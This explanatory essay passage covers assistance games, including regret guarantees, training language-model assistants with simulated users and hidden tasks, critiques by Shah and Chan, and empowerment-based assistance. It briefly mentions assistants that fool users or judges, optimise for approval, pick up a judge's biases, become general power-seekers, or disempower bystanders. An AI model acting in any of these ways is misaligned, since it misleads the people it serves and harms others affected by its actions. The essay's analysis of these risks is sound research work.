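With α = 1, regret compares the players with the best pair. The guarantee is that, for α = 1 − 1/e, regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, though the players may need 16 times as many rounds to halve it. If they agree beforehand on how to translate sequences of her actions into policies for the assistant, regret grows only about as fast as √T, and four times as many rounds are enough to halve the average shortfall.

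A small example explains the odd fraction. Suppose a person wants one of six snacks each round, each equally often, and has two buttons to signal with. The assistant can bring one of three platters, and they both score 1 if the platter includes the snack she wants.

| Platter | Snacks on it |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The best plan uses one button for A and the other for B, and it always succeeds. A simple planner that assigns the buttons one at a time starts with C, because C has the most snacks. Either of the other platters then adds only one more snack, so its plan succeeds 5/6 of the time.

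With k buttons, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap between the planner's score and the best possible one. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best score. This bound is 1/4 for two buttons and approaches 1/e as the number of buttons grows. It holds because a platter adds less when the others already cover most of its snacks, a property called submodularity. In the full game, the person's actions can also earn reward directly, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues need a more elaborate algorithm to guarantee the same share of the best score.

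With two buttons and three platters, a computer can try every plan. But with 20 possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10³⁰ pairs of policies. Choosing platters to cover as many snacks as possible is called the maximum coverage problem. Guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is as hard as solving any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If two players could quickly learn to exceed that fraction in every assistance game, anyone could solve these problems by simulating the players. Since learners may make random choices, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast algorithms using random choices could solve every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists doubt that they can.

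The guarantee requires a lot of the person, who has to calculate good joint policies from her past preferences and change her signals rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant's part is easier, since the assistant can use any of a broad class of standard learning algorithms. The computing time is polynomial in the number of possible preferences, which is still impractical when there are 10⁴⁰⁰ of them.

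### Conversations as assistance games

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. Each message would be an action, and θ would be a description of a task that a simulated user could see but the assistant couldn't. The simulated user would be a language model told to act as someone with that task, perhaps after extra training on real chats. Another language model would read the task and judge whether the conversation had accomplished it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and fooling the user wouldn't help it unless it also fooled the judge. For programming, θ could be a set of tests. If some tests were hidden from the user, the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs the user would never notice.

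Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, trained assistants to write programs with a simulated collaborator who could see the finished program. The assistant started with a short description and could ask questions for up to ten rounds. It earned a reward of 1 if its final program passed ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. During training, a separate model that could also see the finished program judged each message, so the assistant could learn which questions were useful without relying only on the final score. Assistants trained this way succeeded about 6 percentage points more often than those trained with other methods for learning from whole conversations. But the collaborator always had a complete answer to consult, while a real person may have only a rough idea of what she wants, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

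*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the full proposal. The simulated users and judges knew what the user wanted, while the assistant saw only the conversation. The researchers trained copies of the same small language model, changing only the simulated user. They then had 283 people work on writing tasks and choose between two assistants' replies at each turn, and also ran an automatic test on real users' requests.

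| Simulated user in training | People preferred it to the untrained assistant | It beat the untrained assistant in the automatic test |
|---|---|---|
| a language model told to act as a user | 51% | 55% |
| the same, with varied personalities | not tested | 61% |
| a model trained on real users' messages | 58% | 68% |

The cheapest human model produced an assistant that people liked no better than the untrained one. This assistant had trained with an unusually cooperative partner, and it scored 88.5 out of 100 with that partner but 72.9 with a more realistic simulated user. An assistant trained with the realistic user scored 82.5 with that user and 88.7 with the cooperative one. Using a larger language model to simulate the user brought no significant improvement unless the model was trained on real messages. As in Minecraft, the improvement came from data from real people, which Laidlaw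 and colleagues had mentioned only as a possible addition.

We can learn little about deception from these results. In the study with people, Suh and colleagues measured which reply participants preferred, and preference is again a kind of approval. They also note that an assistant can learn the biases of the model that judges it, so they used different judges for the automatic test.

Other training methods reward something different from completing the hidden task. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) lists several that reward useful questions, including one that counts the information gained at each turn. Rewarding information can encourage questions like the one about house paint in the kitchen case, which was informative but useless for the pie. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes training an assistant to maximise its average per-turn rating from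 a simulated user, who assesses every reply in the first person. If those ratings are the reward, the assistant is again working for approval, even though the user is simulated.

### Whether a trained network reasons this way

Rohin Shah likes assistance games as a framework but has given a reason for not working on them. Deep learning searches for a program that scores well in training, and the intelligence is in the program it finds. The safety arguments for assistance games apply only if that program is uncertain about what people want and learns from what they do. But training only constrains the program's behavior on the training examples, and many programs could behave the same way on those examples but work differently internally. Shah said he would be more enthusiastic about assistance games if advanced AI were likely to come from explicit planning or search.

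Suppose a Minecraft assistant always breaks the remaining wrong blocks in a wall after the person breaks one. It might have inferred how high the person wants the wall, or it might have learned to break whatever looks like the block the person just broke. Both could produce the same behavior in training, but if the person's little brother took over the controls and started knocking down a finished wall, an assistant that had learned to copy would help him.

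AssistanceZero predicts the goal explicitly and plans by search, so it looks like the kind of system Shah had in mind. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that the trained assistant did just as well when it followed the policy output without search, still building about 27% of the house. Search was needed to train the policy, but the finished assistant can be an ordinary network. The same network also predicts the goal, but training doesn't guarantee that the policy will use that prediction sensibly in a new situation.

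One response is to keep the assistant's belief about what the user wants outside the network, where people can inspect it. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) has a language model list possible goals in plain English, with a probability for each, and revise both the goals and their probabilities as the conversation goes on. In three kinds of task, this served users' preferences better than relying on the conversation alone. But a trained network still decides how to revise the list, so Shah's objection applies to that step.

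Lawrence Chan, the first author of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, was more pessimistic about the field when he looked back in 2026. He thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. By 2022, developers had settled on RLHF, a cruder method. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan still defends his main point that people often have to discover what they like, and that a machine can go badly wrong by ignoring this. But he says it isn't obvious how to build this into an algorithm. In his own experiments, he avoided the question by training a network against simulated people, and he wishes he had used data from real people.

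The recent experiments weaken the claim that the approach is too hard to apply to language models. Suh's assistants trained in something very close to an assistance game, with simulated users based on real messages. But each user had a fixed intent from the start, so the experiments don't address Chan's point about people who are still finding out what they want.

### Helping without guessing the goal

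Some researchers avoid inferring θ by training the assistant to increase the person's empowerment, meaning her influence over what happens next. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures empowerment by the mutual information between her action and the later state of the world, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. For example, if she chooses equally often among four doors, her choice has 2 bits of influence when each door leads to a different room and none when they all lead to the same room.

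This measure gives a sensible answer for the pie. A plain crust leaves the filling up to her, which is worth 1.3 bits at the probabilities used earlier, while a finished apple pie leaves her no choice. But the measure doesn't account for how much she cares about each choice. Two light switches that she idly flicks at random are worth 2 bits, so an assistant maximizing the measure would offer her the switches over the choice of filling if it could offer only one. The paper proves that empowerment sets a lower limit on how well she does on average, but only under certain assumptions. One is that her possible goals are spread evenly over everything that might happen, which is unlikely for someone who cares about pie and not about light switches.

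*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming. The assistant learns to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. To find that point, a language model estimates the probability of each next piece of text and multiplies the probabilities until the product falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6 and the next pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the assistant learns to write three pieces, because the fourth lowers the product from 0.73 to 0.36. The method needs only existing programs and no human ratings.

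In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than one that simply kept its suggestions short. It made about 208 suggestions per person, while the other assistant made 333. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The study used problems from programming competitions, so the method may need a better estimate of what is predictable in ordinary software.

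Completing only a person's predictable actions doesn't work well in every setting. In the Minecraft experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistant that acted only when it was confident of the person's next action. It built about 2% of the house, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero with the same simulated person. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would become a general power-seeker.

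Empowering one person can also take influence away from others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, so that nobody else can plan a meeting. They simulated assistants that moved boxes around a grid to help one user while a bystander pursued her own goals. Depending on the set-up, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the grids. An assistance game can have the same problem if θ covers only the user's own plans. But if the manager would mind shutting her colleagues out, θ can include that preference, which a measure of her influence cannot capture.
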